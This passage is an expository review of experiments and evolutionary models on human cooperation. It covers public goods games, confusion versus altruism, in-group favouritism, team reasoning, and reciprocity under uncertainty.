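When experimenters end a public goods game and then unexpectedly restart it, contributions jump briefly. This "restart effect" is hard to reconcile with the confused learners hypothesis, because people who have learned that giving loses them money should still know it when the game restarts. Researchers have often taken the effect as a sign of altruism.

Burton-Chellew reproduced the restart effect, a jump in contributions when the game is restarted, in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic* (2022). The jump disappeared when contributions were invisible, so that players could no longer influence their groupmates. Contributions still jumped when players knew their partners were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. He concluded that the effect comes from a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about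 the payoffs.

The first result is good evidence that people give more after a restart in order to influence others, but it doesn't show whether they do so for their own benefit or the group's. A selfish player who wants to profit from the others' contributions needs them to see what she gives, and so does a player who thinks as a member of the group and wants to get everyone cooperating again.

The result with computers is harder to explain by group identity, since few people would think of themselves and three computer programs as "we". If the confusion were only that players had forgotten what a token returns, they should have given more after the restart whether or not anyone could see their contributions. The two results fit together better if some players wrongly believed that the computers would follow their example.

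### Learning from earnings

If people learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when they can easily see how their own choices affect those earnings. Burton-Chellew and West used this idea to compare the 237 public goods games in their analysis, which involved 17,940 people. They calculated how much of the possible variation in a player's payoff depends on her own contribution. If *r* is the return to the giver from one token and *N* is the number of players, her influence is

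(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(*N* − 1)].

In the four-player game, this ratio is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. With 100 players and a return of 0.3, it is only about 0.02, because her choice makes little difference compared with those of the other 99.

In an experiment to check that influence affects learning, 216 people put virtual coins into a "black box" that paid coins back. They were playing a public goods game but did not know that other people were involved, so they could not have been trying to help a group or reacting to free riders. When influence was 43 percent, contributions still fell from 46 to 15 percent of the maximum over 16 rounds, much as they do in ordinary public goods games. When it was 11 or 12 percent, contributions finished at just over half of the maximum.

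Across the 237 games, contributions started at an average of 49 percent and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs. This pattern alone does not rule out conditional cooperation, because influence is lower in large groups and when the return is high, which is also when each contributed token does more good. Generous people might be more patient with free riders when there is more to lose. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and none fitted the data nearly as well as learning did. However, they had only averages from published experiments, so they could not follow how any individual learned.

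In ten games, players got back more than one token for each token they contributed, so giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Yet people began by giving only about 66 percent of their tokens. Confusion explains this, and spite might too, but neither selfishness nor generosity does.

In most experiments, players see both their own earnings and what the others gave, so it is hard to know which they are responding to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They had 616 people play nine rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the running example. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only what others gave.

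Contributions also fell faster when players saw both their own earnings and what others gave than when they saw only what others gave. A player who fully understands the game can work out her earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should give her no new information. This result strongly supports learning as an explanation for the decline, although a player who already understands what she is losing may mind it more when she sees the figure on the screen.

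The results do not justify Burton-Chellew and Guérin's claim that seeing others' contributions had a negligible effect. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval included differences of up to about 2.2 points. Disappointment with free riders could therefore still have caused some of the decline.

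At the end, the researchers asked whether someone who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round should base her contribution on what the others contribute. The answer is no, because she should always give nothing. Only 25 percent got this right, and 53 percent answered "yes". In a final round with computers, where contributions benefited nobody, 77 percent of those who had not answered correctly gave something, compared with 49 percent of those who had. Misunderstanding clearly matters, but it does not explain why people who understood this point still gave.

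Participants also chose the description that best fitted their motives when they played with people. Most (54 percent) said they wanted to make as much money for themselves as possible, and 28 percent said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes. Only 12 percent said they wanted the group to make as much as possible even at their own expense, the option closest to group identity. Tocqueville's doubts about stated motives apply here too, though Burton-Chellew and Guérin think people would rather not admit to selfishness.

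### The dispute over the quiz

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, blamed the confusion in earlier experiments on poor instruction. They gave participants more training, including a quiz that everyone had to answer correctly before continuing. On a further question testing understanding, only 2.5 percent of participants in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second showed that they had misunderstood the game. People gave significantly more to human partners than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggested that those who gave to computers were mainly following social norms.

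Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. In the second one, Wang and colleagues had also asked the older question from the 2016 study, and 74 percent of participants got it wrong even though they had passed the quiz. The two questions were roughly as follows:

- **Wang and colleagues:** In a one-shot game, the other members of your group contribute 30 in total. How much should you contribute to maximise your own benefit?
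- **The 2016 study:** If a player wants to maximise her earnings in any one round, does the amount she should contribute depend on what the others contribute?

Someone who understands the game should answer "nothing" and "no", but the questions can detect different mistakes. The first fixes the others' contributions at 30, so a participant only has to see that each token she gives returns less than a token to her. She could answer correctly even if she believed that in the real game her giving would lead the others to give more in the same round. The second question leaves the others' contributions open, so the same belief could lead her to answer "yes". Strømland and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that she moves first and that the others will see her choice before making their own. In such a game, giving might well increase her earnings.

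Wang and colleagues considered the older question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. They may be partly right, because its wording is abstract. A hurried reader could think it asks whether her *earnings* depend on what others contribute, which they do. But people in Lausanne who got a similar question wrong were also more likely to give money to computers, which suggests that answers to the question are related to how people play.

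Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 participants. The participants had also passed quiz questions, yet about 40 percent incorrectly answered a question similar to the one from Wang and colleagues. They behaved differently in the game from those who answered correctly. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between behaviour and answers to the older question, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one.

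Better training may explain why so few people failed the newer question. But Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual instructions, so we cannot tell how much difference the training made.

Fosgaard's earlier experiment also tested whether people knew which contributions were best for the group, and many did not. Someone who wants to do her part but doesn't realise that the group earns most when everyone gives everything may contribute less than she otherwise would. Confusion can therefore make people seem less cooperative than they are, as well as more. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared a standard public goods game with one in which players had limited information, and likewise concluded that confusion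 does not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are. Wang and colleagues stood by their view in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024).

### Doubling the benefit

People who understand a public goods game and care about its results should give more when giving does more good at a lower cost. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) tested this with Austrian students and members of the British public, who each made a single contribution in a group of four. Each contributed token returned either 0.4 or 0.8 to every player.

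Doubling the return did not significantly change contributions, which averaged between 40 and 50 percent of the maximum throughout. The main experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. This result conflicts with the earlier one-shot games in which contributions rose steeply with the return. Struwe and colleagues note that most previous studies had people make repeated decisions or consider several possible situations, which may have drawn their attention to the difference in returns.

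The result is a problem for several theories. When the return rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the cost of giving a token falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the total benefit to the other three players doubles to 2.4. A player should now contribute if the weight she gives to the others' total payoff is more than 1/13, compared with 1/3 before. Someone who brings habits from repeated games should also respond, because the continuation probability needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/12. Team reasoning fits the result better, because giving everything is the best plan for the group at either return, but it doesn't explain why people gave less than half.

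Players might not respond to the return because they do not understand what it means for them. Struwe and colleagues reject this explanation, pointing out that contributions were not random and that only 2.8 percent of participants reported not fully understanding the task. Neither point is very convincing, because people can act consistently on a mistaken belief without realizing it is mistaken. Their better evidence is that participants' stated motives matched their contributions. Those who wanted to increase everyone's welfare gave about 24 percentage points more, and those who distrusted the others gave about 15 points less. However, participants stated their motives after contributing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

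Contributions also closely followed what people expected others to give, and those expectations did not change when the return doubled. Perhaps many people try to match what they expect others to give and pay little attention to the return.

### How much cooperation is left to explain

One way to estimate deliberate cooperation is to subtract what people give to computers from what they give to each other. In the experiment with 845 people, this leaves less than one token out of 20. But the subtraction assumes that people who gave to computers by mistake or out of habit would have given little to human partners if they had thought clearly about the game, when some of them might have chosen to give just as much.

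The 140 participants who never gave anything to computers provide a more useful test, since confusion about how to maximise their earnings is unlikely to explain how they then played with people. Of these, 67 (48 percent) gave something to people. That is similar to the cooperation rate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas run by Gächter and colleagues, whose participants had to show that they understood the payoffs. But the 140 were only a sixth of the sample, and we can't assume that everyone else would have behaved like them with better instruction.

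The usual starting contribution of 40 to 50 percent probably overstates how much people knowingly give up for others, but confusion still leaves a good deal of cooperation unexplained. Most participants were anonymous strangers whom the experimenters had grouped at random. If people cooperate because they identify with a group, they should cooperate only slightly more with such strangers than with computers, but much more with people they consider part of their own group.

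## Experiments on group membership

To test whether group membership affects cooperation, experimenters keep the payoffs fixed and change only whether a participant's partner belongs to the same group. If participants treat insiders better than outsiders, experimenters still have to test whether participants do so because they hope for something in return.

### Minimal groups

In experiments published in 1971, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been divided into two groups based on a minor difference, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The boys didn't know who else was in their group and never met as a group. Psychologists call groups like these minimal groups. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and their groups.

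Most boys favoured their own group. One set of options ran from 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider, through 13 each, to 7 for the insider and 1 for the outsider. The first option gave the insider the most money and had the largest total, but the boys' choices leaned towards the last. They accepted less for their own group to put it ahead of the other. A boy who favoured insiders only because he hoped they would repay him had no reason to give them less.

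The boys gave up nothing by making these choices, however, so they were not facing a social dilemma. Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer tested group labels in a social dilemma in *Effects of Group Identity on Resource Use in a Simulated Commons Dilemma* (1984). Participants drew from a shared pool, and each did better by taking more, but the pool would run out if everyone did so. In one experiment, students believed they were sharing the pool with elderly people from the same town. The researchers reminded some students that everyone lived in the town, and reminded others of the difference between young and old. The students reminded of their shared town were more likely to limit what they took when the pool was shrinking.

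They may have cared more about their fellow residents or trusted them more to hold back too, since a label can affect both concern and trust.

Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li estimated how much more people care about members of their own group than about outsiders in *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (2009). They grouped people by taste in paintings, let each group chat online about another pair of paintings, and then had them play a series of two-person games for money. They used the players' choices to estimate the weight people gave to the other player's payoff. When people were ahead of the other player, the weight was about 0.32 for an outsider and 0.47 for a member of their own group. When they were behind, it was −0.11 for an outsider and close to zero for a member of their own group.

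We can apply these estimates to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the other player cooperates, defecting would put you ahead, so you would cooperate only if the weight you give his payoff when you are ahead is more than 1/3. The estimate for insiders is well above this and the one for outsiders is just below it. If he defects, cooperating would put you behind, and both estimates for that case are well below the 1/3 you would need. An average participant would therefore cooperate with an insider whom she expected to cooperate, and defect otherwise. The estimate for outsiders is so close to 1/3 that the difference may not be meaningful, but the example shows how a moderate change in concern could make a large difference to cooperation.

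### Platoons and nations

Groups outside the laboratory usually have a shared history, but their members have often chosen each other, so friends may cooperate because cooperative people make friends with each other. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier avoided this problem in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (2006) by studying trainee officers whom the Swiss army had assigned to platoons at random. The platoons then lived and trained together for several weeks. The trainees played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could pass points to the other and the experimenters doubled whatever was passed, which gave the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the game above.

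Trainees cooperated more with members of their own platoon than with members of other platoons. The army had formed the platoons at random, so membership must have caused the difference. Platoon mates knew each other, had helped each other and would go on living together, and any of these could explain the effect. They also expected more cooperation from each other. Choices were anonymous, so a trainee's partner could not single him out for thanks afterwards, but he may still have cooperated because he was used to platoon mates returning favours.

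Goette and his co-authors also let trainees pay to punish someone for defecting against a third person. The trainees punished more heavily when the victim belonged to their own platoon. They had lost nothing from the defection and gained nothing from the punishment, so this is easier to explain by loyalty than by an expected return.

*The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions* (2012), by the same researchers, compared platoons with minimal groups. People favoured insiders in both, but more strongly in the platoons. The pattern of punishment also differed in kind, so minimal-group experiments, such as those using Klee and Kandinsky paintings, may be a poor guide to how real groups enforce their norms.

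Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). On average, people cooperated more with insiders by 0.32 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 50 and 63 percent cooperating. This came more from extra kindness to insiders than from unkindness to outsiders. A threat from outside may still matter. In the experiments in *Identity, Cooperation, and Punishment* (2007), hearing that the other group had a low opinion of their own was enough to make people treat the two groups differently.

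*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), by Angelo Romano and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 18,411 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots than with the other partners, and the size of this difference was similar across the 42 nations. The researchers had expected that the rule of law or exposure to disease might explain variation between nations, but they found little variation.

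### Talking about "us"

Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell tried to rule out expected returns as a reason to cooperate. They divided 14 strangers at random into two groups of seven in separate rooms and gave each person $6. A person could keep the money or give it away, in which case the experimenters doubled it and shared the $12 among six other people. If all seven members of a group gave to each other, each received $12, but each did $6 better by keeping the money, whatever the others did. Choices were anonymous, and the players had no further dealings with each other.

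Some groups discussed the decision first and others did not. The experimenters also varied whether the money would go to the giver's own group or to the group in the other room. In half the sessions, they announced a change of recipients just before people chose. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* reports the percentages of people who gave.

| Who people first thought would benefit | Who would actually benefit | No discussion | Discussion |
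|---|---|---|---|
| **Own group** | Own group | 37% | 79% |
| **Own group** | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| **Other group** | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| **Other group** | Other group | 20% | 30% |

Discussion more than doubled giving when the money was for the participants' own group throughout, but raised it only from 20 to 30 percent when the money was for the other group throughout. Dawes and his co-authors concluded that people were acting to help their own group. A selfish person would have kept the money in every case, and someone moved by conscience alone would have given as readily to the other group, since the strangers there would gain just as much. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) argued more broadly that people will cooperate without any selfish incentive and that this sociability evolved in small groups.

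The two middle rows of the table complicate this conclusion. People who had talked about helping their own group still gave 59 percent of the time after learning that the money would go to the other room, compared with 30 percent without discussion. Loyalty to the people who would benefit can't explain this increase. People who had talked about giving to the other room, then learned that their own group would benefit, gave no more than those who hadn't talked. If ten minutes of conversation had been enough to make them care about each other, they should have given more.

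The content of a group's discussion seems to have mattered more than the discussion itself. A group that expects to benefit can agree that everyone should give, and its members may stick to the agreement even when the recipients change. A group that expects outsiders to benefit may well agree to keep the money, since that is the best plan for its members. Such agreements still involve thinking about what "we" should do, but they also involve promises, which people may keep without identifying with anyone.

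Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that discussion increases cooperation through promises and by bringing social norms to mind, not by strengthening group identity. To separate these explanations, the experiments in *Encouraging cooperation* had people discuss something unrelated to the dilemma, so that they could get to know each other without making promises about the dilemma. Dividing people into minimal groups produced some solidarity, but the effect was fairly weak. Cooperation rose when people first worked together on an unrelated coordination task with real consequences, which the paper attributes to norms of cooperation.

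Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp write in *The Group Discussion Effect* that the benefit of discussion is one of the most consistent findings in research on social dilemmas, but that research on why it occurs is inconclusive. They think several processes work together. The Dawes experiments are still strong evidence against selfishness as an explanation, since neither a promise nor loyalty to the group would have led a selfish person to give up $6 in private.

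### Expecting help from insiders

Tajfel's boys were less disinterested than they appear. None could give money to himself, but each knew that other boys were also dividing money and that he would receive some of it. If each boy expected his own group to favour him, he may have felt he should favour them in return.

In 1989, Jacob Rabbie and colleagues varied who decided how much a participant received. Participants who depended only on their own group favoured it, as usual, but those who depended only on the other group gave more to that group. The hope of a return can explain this result, but loyalty cannot. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), David Karp and colleagues removed the dependence by paying each participant a fixed amount. The participants no longer favoured their own group to any significant extent.

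Toshio Yamagishi, one of Karp's co-authors, developed the hypothesis of bounded generalized reciprocity from results like these. According to this hypothesis, people help members of their own group because they expect help from other members, though not necessarily the ones they helped, and want to avoid a reputation that would exclude them from this exchange. They don't have to reason this through each time, since seeing that someone belongs to the group may be enough to trigger the habit of helping.

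If people favour insiders out of enlightened self-interest, they should do so only when both sides know that they share a group. Suppose Anna knows that Ben is in her group, but Ben doesn't know which group Anna is in. Ben has no reason to treat her as an insider, and he won't think less of her as a group member if she defects. So if Anna favours her group because she expects help from it, she should treat Ben like an outsider. If she favours it because she cares about its members, she should still favour Ben, who is still one of them.

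Yamagishi, Nobuhito Jin and Toko Kiyonari tested this in Prisoner's Dilemmas between members of minimal groups. People cooperated more with members of their own group when both players knew that they shared a group, but not when only the person choosing knew. In *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (2008), Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune found the same pattern in a dictator game, where the recipient can't do anything in return. This suggests that givers cared about what the recipient would think of them as a fellow member.

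Francesco Guala, Luigi Mittone and Matteo Ploner repeated the test in *Group Membership, Team Preferences, and Expectations* (2013), using a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two levels of cooperation and three ways of forming groups. One of the three failed to create any sense of identity. With the other two, shared membership consistently raised cooperation when both players knew about it, but its effect was inconsistent when only one knew.

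People also seem to know that insiders behave this way. In *Group-Based Trust in Strangers* (2009), Margaret Foddy, Michael Platow and Yamagishi let participants choose whether to receive an unknown share of money from an insider or an outsider. Most chose the insider, even if they had a lower opinion of their own group than of the other. This preference disappeared when participants learned that the person dividing the money didn't know their group.

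Evidence on the order of moves supports the same conclusion. Yamagishi and Kiyonari found in *The Group as the Container of Generalized Reciprocity* (2000) that people favoured insiders when both players chose at the same time, but not when they moved first and the partner would see their choice before responding. Someone who moves first can hope that any partner will return her cooperation, so she has less need to rely on the group. If people favoured insiders simply because they cared more about them, the order of moves should not have mattered.

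The meta-analysis by Balliet and his co-authors broadly supports Yamagishi. Favouritism was stronger when both players knew they shared a group, and also when they chose at the same time. It was 0.42 standard deviations in social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on the other, and 0.19 in dictator games and similar situations.

But an effect of 0.19 is easy to miss. An experiment that compared two separate sets of people would need about 435 in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, far more than most laboratory experiments have. The failures to find favouritism when only the chooser knows are therefore good evidence that it is weaker then, but not that it is absent.

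The role of reputation is also in doubt. If people favour insiders to protect their standing in the group, they should do so more when others can see their choices. In the 42-nation experiment, people favoured compatriots whether their choices were private or public. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017), an earlier experiment by Romano and colleagues, found that people behaved better when their reputation was at stake, whether or not they were dealing with insiders, perhaps because people want a good reputation with everyone. This leaves open the other half of Yamagishi's hypothesis, that people cooperate with insiders because they expect insiders to cooperate.

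Yamagishi's test counts against the idea that people give a fixed extra weight to insiders' payoffs, but not against Sugden's theory of team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do. Sugden's team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group too. Ben can't identify with a pair that he doesn't know exists, so team reasoning would not lead her to cooperate with him. Sugden's theory therefore makes the same prediction as Yamagishi's.

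Dictator games don't separate these theories well either. The recipient does nothing, so there is no joint plan to carry out, and giving him money doesn't raise the total. Team reasoning aimed at the highest total therefore gives no reason to share. Like Yamagishi's theory, it predicts less favouritism in dictator games than in social dilemmas.

Only expected reciprocity explains why people favoured outsiders who controlled their pay. Identity is the only explanation that easily accounts for the boys who gave their own group less money to widen the gap between groups, or for the trainees who paid to punish offences against platoon mates. Both explanations fit the greater cooperation with townspeople, platoon mates and compatriots, because in most of these experiments both sides knew they belonged to the same group.

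### Tests of team reasoning

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) looked for team reasoning in games where it leads to a different choice from selfish reasoning. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium, but both players would earn more from a different outcome. The 81 participants, mostly students, played anonymously with someone in the same room. One of their choices in each experiment, picked at random, counted for real money.

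In the first experiment, each decision came with a story. Participants chose from five ways of assigning money to themselves and the other player, including one that paid them the most and one with the highest combined total. In the table below, the cost is the money a participant gave up by choosing the highest combined total instead of the most for herself, and the gain is the extra money the other player received as a result.

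| Story | Cost to self | Gain to other | Chose highest total | Chose most for self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collecting for charity with a best friend** | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| **Collecting for a campaign with a fellow member** | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| **Entering a prize draw with a neighbour** | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| **Playing online poker with a classmate** | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

The stories had no effect on the money, which always went to the two players. Yet far more people gave up £1 to bring the other player £2 in the charity story than to bring the other player £4 in the prize draw. Someone who always gave the same weight to others' payoffs would have been more willing to give up the £1 in the prize draw. The story must have changed either that weight or how people thought about the decision. Bacharach would say that collecting for a cause encourages people to think as "we",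 while gambling encourages them to think as "I". But people may also have followed a norm, since keeping the money is normal at poker but looks bad when collecting for charity.

The second experiment used five games without stories, each with three options. In every game, most players chose the option that led to the joint outcome, with 86 percent choosing it in one game and between 53 and 57 percent in the others. Colman and colleagues concluded that team reasoning predicted choices better than standard game theory did.

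Standard game theory predicted these choices badly, but team reasoning is not the only alternative. In the game where 86 percent chose the joint option, a player who wanted the highest total for the two players would choose it whatever she thought the other would do. A selfish player who thought the other was equally likely to choose any of the three options would also choose it, because she could expect £7.33 from it and no more than £6.67 from either of the others. The result is therefore what we would expect from altruists, or from selfish people who don't think far ahead.

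In all five games, more than three quarters of those who chose the joint option expected the other player to choose it too. A selfish player with that expectation should have switched, which in four of the games would have earned her an extra £1 and cost the other player £3. But she would have had reason not to switch in those four games if she gave more than 1/4 of the weight to his payoff and the rest to her own. *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, by Shank, Kashima and colleagues, reports that the psychologist Paul Van Lange showed that giving equal weight to both players' payoffs can account for these findings without any special form of reasoning. Equal weighting does not explain why people were so confident about each other, whereas team reasoning would. However, people often expect others to think as they do, which could also explain their confidence, and the experimenters did not vary whether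 the players shared a group.

The Hi-Lo game avoids this problem, because caring about the other player makes no difference in it. But nearly everyone chooses Hi, so researchers can't use it to tell who is reasoning as a team. They have turned to a harder version. Two players each see four cards, three worth 10 and one worth 9. Each card has a hidden pattern on its back, and the players win its value only if they pick the very same card. The computer shuffles the cards separately for each player, so they can't agree on "the one on the left".

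A player who thinks her partner will pick at random should choose a 10, because a one-in-four chance of 10 is better than a one-in-four chance of 9. If both players do this, they have only a one-in-three chance of picking the same 10, so each can expect about 3.3. If they both choose the 9, they get 9 each. A player who asks "what should we do?" should notice this and choose the 9. As in Hi-Lo, altruism won't help her.

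Experiments testing team reasoning have had mixed results. Karpus and Gold describe an experiment by Bardsley and others in which participants in Amsterdam mostly chose as team reasoners would, while those in Nottingham mostly chose the highest number. The experimenters suspected that other tasks in the same session had influenced these choices, because the Amsterdam participants had also been picking the odd one out from lists of words, while the Nottingham tasks gave people more scope to choose their favourites. In a related experiment by Marco Faillo and others, in which players had to pick the same slice of a pie, team reasoning correctly predicted the most common choice in 7 of 11 games. Its predictions were least accurate when the team's best option offered less money than the others and was no fairer.

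*Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) measured whether players identified with each other, which none of these experiments did. The researchers first recruited 632 British and American students online and tried to make half of them feel like a team. These students counted words like "we" and "our" in a passage, played with someone of the same nationality and political preference, and read instructions that called that person "your partner". They also shared a single roll of a die that could treble both players' winnings. The rest counted words like "they", had separate rolls and read about "the other person".

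The minimal groups had no apparent effect. After the game, participants chose the pair of overlapping circles that best showed how close they felt to the other player, and the two halves of the sample gave nearly the same answers. They also chose the team option about equally often, in a little under five of ten rounds. These results made Thom and colleagues sceptical of minimal groups. They cite other experiments in which minimal labels had no effect but stronger ways of forming groups sometimes worked. They also note that any effect might have worn off before they measured it.

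People who felt closer to their partner chose the team option more often, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in their choices. Controlling for how similar people thought their partner was reduced the correlation to 0.13.

For the second experiment, the researchers asked people to bring a friend to the laboratory. Of the 220 participants, some then played with their friend and others with a stranger. Friends felt far closer to each other than strangers did, but they matched no more often and chose the team option no more often on average, with both groups choosing it in about 10 of 20 rounds. Closeness again correlated with team choices among strangers (0.25), but not among friends.

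When the researchers grouped participants by their overall pattern of choices, 46 percent of those playing with strangers looked like team reasoners, compared with 21 percent of those playing with friends. They suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices, instead of asking what the pair should do. If so, the friends overestimated how well they knew each other, because their guesses about how their partner was thinking were not positively related to what the partner reported.

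Strangers who felt closer to each other were more likely to find the team option, and only a theory that links identity to reasoning can easily explain this. Nobody had to make a sacrifice, so there was no favour to return, and altruism makes no difference in this game. But the link between closeness and team choices is weak, and team choices did not increase when the experimenters greatly increased closeness by pairing friends. Closeness to a friend may also be the wrong measure, because someone can be very fond of a friend and still treat a guessing game as a matter of predicting what the friend will choose.

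Cohesion does seem to help groups in a different kind of coordination game, the weak-link game, where everyone's earnings depend on whoever makes the least effort. *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2019) found that groups whose members felt close were more likely to reach outcomes that were better for everyone. This was mainly because members expected more of each other, not because they cared more about each other's earnings. Sugden's version of team reasoning fits this result well, since it requires assurance about the other members. Ordinary self-interest fits it too, because it pays to make an effort in this game if you are confident that everyone else will.

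### Generosity beyond the group

If loyalty to a group were the main source of generosity, the most generous people might also be the most partial to their own group. Earlier studies had variously found a positive relationship between generosity and partiality, a negative one, and none. *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism* (Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) examined the relationship in 4,846 people recruited online and randomly assigned to a yellow or a purple team.

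Participants first showed how close they felt to their own team, to the other team and to everyone taking part. They then voted in groups of 18 to 24. If enough people voted for one colour, each member of that team got $2 and each member of the other team got between 50 cents and $1. If neither colour reached the required majority, nobody got anything. Finally, each participant could share 40 cents with a stranger who had not taken part in the vote.

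People who shared more with the stranger felt closer to both teams, but especially to the other team, so they showed less preference for their own. They also felt closer to the participants as a whole and were more willing to vote for the other colour when it was ahead. All these relationships were weak. The strongest had a standardised coefficient of 0.14, meaning that people who shared one standard deviation more felt about a seventh of a standard deviation closer to the participants as a whole.

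The votes are harder to interpret than the feelings, because switching to the winning colour also earns the voter at least 50 cents instead of nothing. Mosleh and colleagues argue that generosity must play a part, since those who shared more were more willing to switch. The teams were also meaningless, and people might be less even-handed about their country or religion.

Neither enlightened self-interest nor loyalty to a yellow or purple team explains why anyone would share money with an anonymous stranger after the game was over. Some who shared may have identified with a larger group that included the stranger, which would be a very broad form of group identity. But identifying with a group that includes everyone they might meet is hard to distinguish from altruism.

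## Evolutionary models of reciprocity and group loyalty

Experiments can show that people favour their own group or help strangers, but not how these tendencies arose. Evolutionary models simulate populations in which more successful strategies spread through inheritance or imitation. If a tendency to cooperate spreads under a wide range of conditions in these simulations, it could have evolved among people too. The models can't show whether that tendency is why a particular farmer clears a channel.

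### Evolved function and motive

The evolutionary payoff of a trait can differ from the motive of the person who has it. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, call the payoff the "deep logic" of selection and the motive the "surface logic" of psychology. People like rich food because calories were scarce for their ancestors, but they eat cake because they enjoy it. Similarly, a traveller who tips a waiter she will never see again gains nothing, though a tendency to treat people well may have benefited her ancestors.

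Sincere loyalty to a group may therefore have spread because it benefited loyal individuals. If people who cared about their group without calculating their own gain received more help than people who did calculate it, reciprocity would explain why loyalty evolved, and group identity would still explain how loyal people behave. Conversely, competition between groups could have spread a selfish concern for one's reputation if villages that gossiped about shirkers displaced villages that didn't.

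### Generosity when the future is uncertain

Even a small chance of meeting again can make cooperation the better strategy. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues used this to explain why people are generous in one-shot encounters (*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, 2011).

In their simulations, 500 players pair off at random in each generation to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some pairs meet once and others repeatedly. Players don't know for certain which kind of pair they are in, but each gets a clue, much as a stranger's local accent suggests that you may meet again. Each player then either plays tit-for-tat or defects in every round. Players who earn more leave more offspring, and the process repeats for 10,000 generations.

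In the first set of simulations, players made the best possible use of the clue to judge whether they would meet only once. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they expected to meet only once, but the probability that they would do so could evolve. The table shows some results when half the pairs met only once and each act of cooperation took 1 from the player and gave the other player 3.

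| Chance that a supposed single meeting is really repeated | Average rounds if repeated | Chance needed for cooperating to pay | Cooperation in supposed single meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

The third column is calculated for someone whose partner plays tit-for-tat. If they meet only once, cooperating earns her 1 less than defecting. If they meet for 10 rounds, cooperating earns her 20, which is 17 more than the 3 she would earn by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the chance that they will play 10 rounds rather than one is more than 1 in 18.

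In a second set of simulations, players always acted on their judgement of whether a game was one-shot or repeated, but the amount of evidence they needed to judge it one-shot could evolve. They became very reluctant to do so. In one example, they cooperated in about 60 percent of true one-shot games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

Players in the two sets behave similarly but have different psychologies. Those in the first know that they will probably never meet again and are generous anyway, which looks like unselfishness. Those in the second act as though they expect a return and are too optimistic about getting one. The same selection pressure could have produced either psychology, so even if this account of our evolution is right, it doesn't settle what people are thinking when they cooperate. It does allow another version of the habit defence of self-interest, in which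 people inherit the habit instead of learning it.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objected that Delton and colleagues had allowed only two strategies. When he added other strategies to the same model, one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. He pointed to earlier work on two variants of tit-for-tat. "Suspicious" players defect in the first round and then copy their partner, while "forgiving" players retaliate only after two defections in a row. If a few suspicious players are present, forgiving players do better than ordinary tit-for-tat players because they keep cooperating after the first defection, and the suspicious players then cooperate too. Once forgiving players are common, suspicious players can spread because their first defection goes unpunished.

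Suspicious players would not take over in a long game with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, although Zefferman wrote that they eventually do. Two suspicious players never begin to cooperate, so they earn only 10 each over 10 rounds, while a forgiving player earns 18 against a suspicious one. In a population of only these two types, suspicious players would settle at one ninth of the total. His example therefore shows that being nice to strangers is not always best, but it does not show that cooperation collapses.

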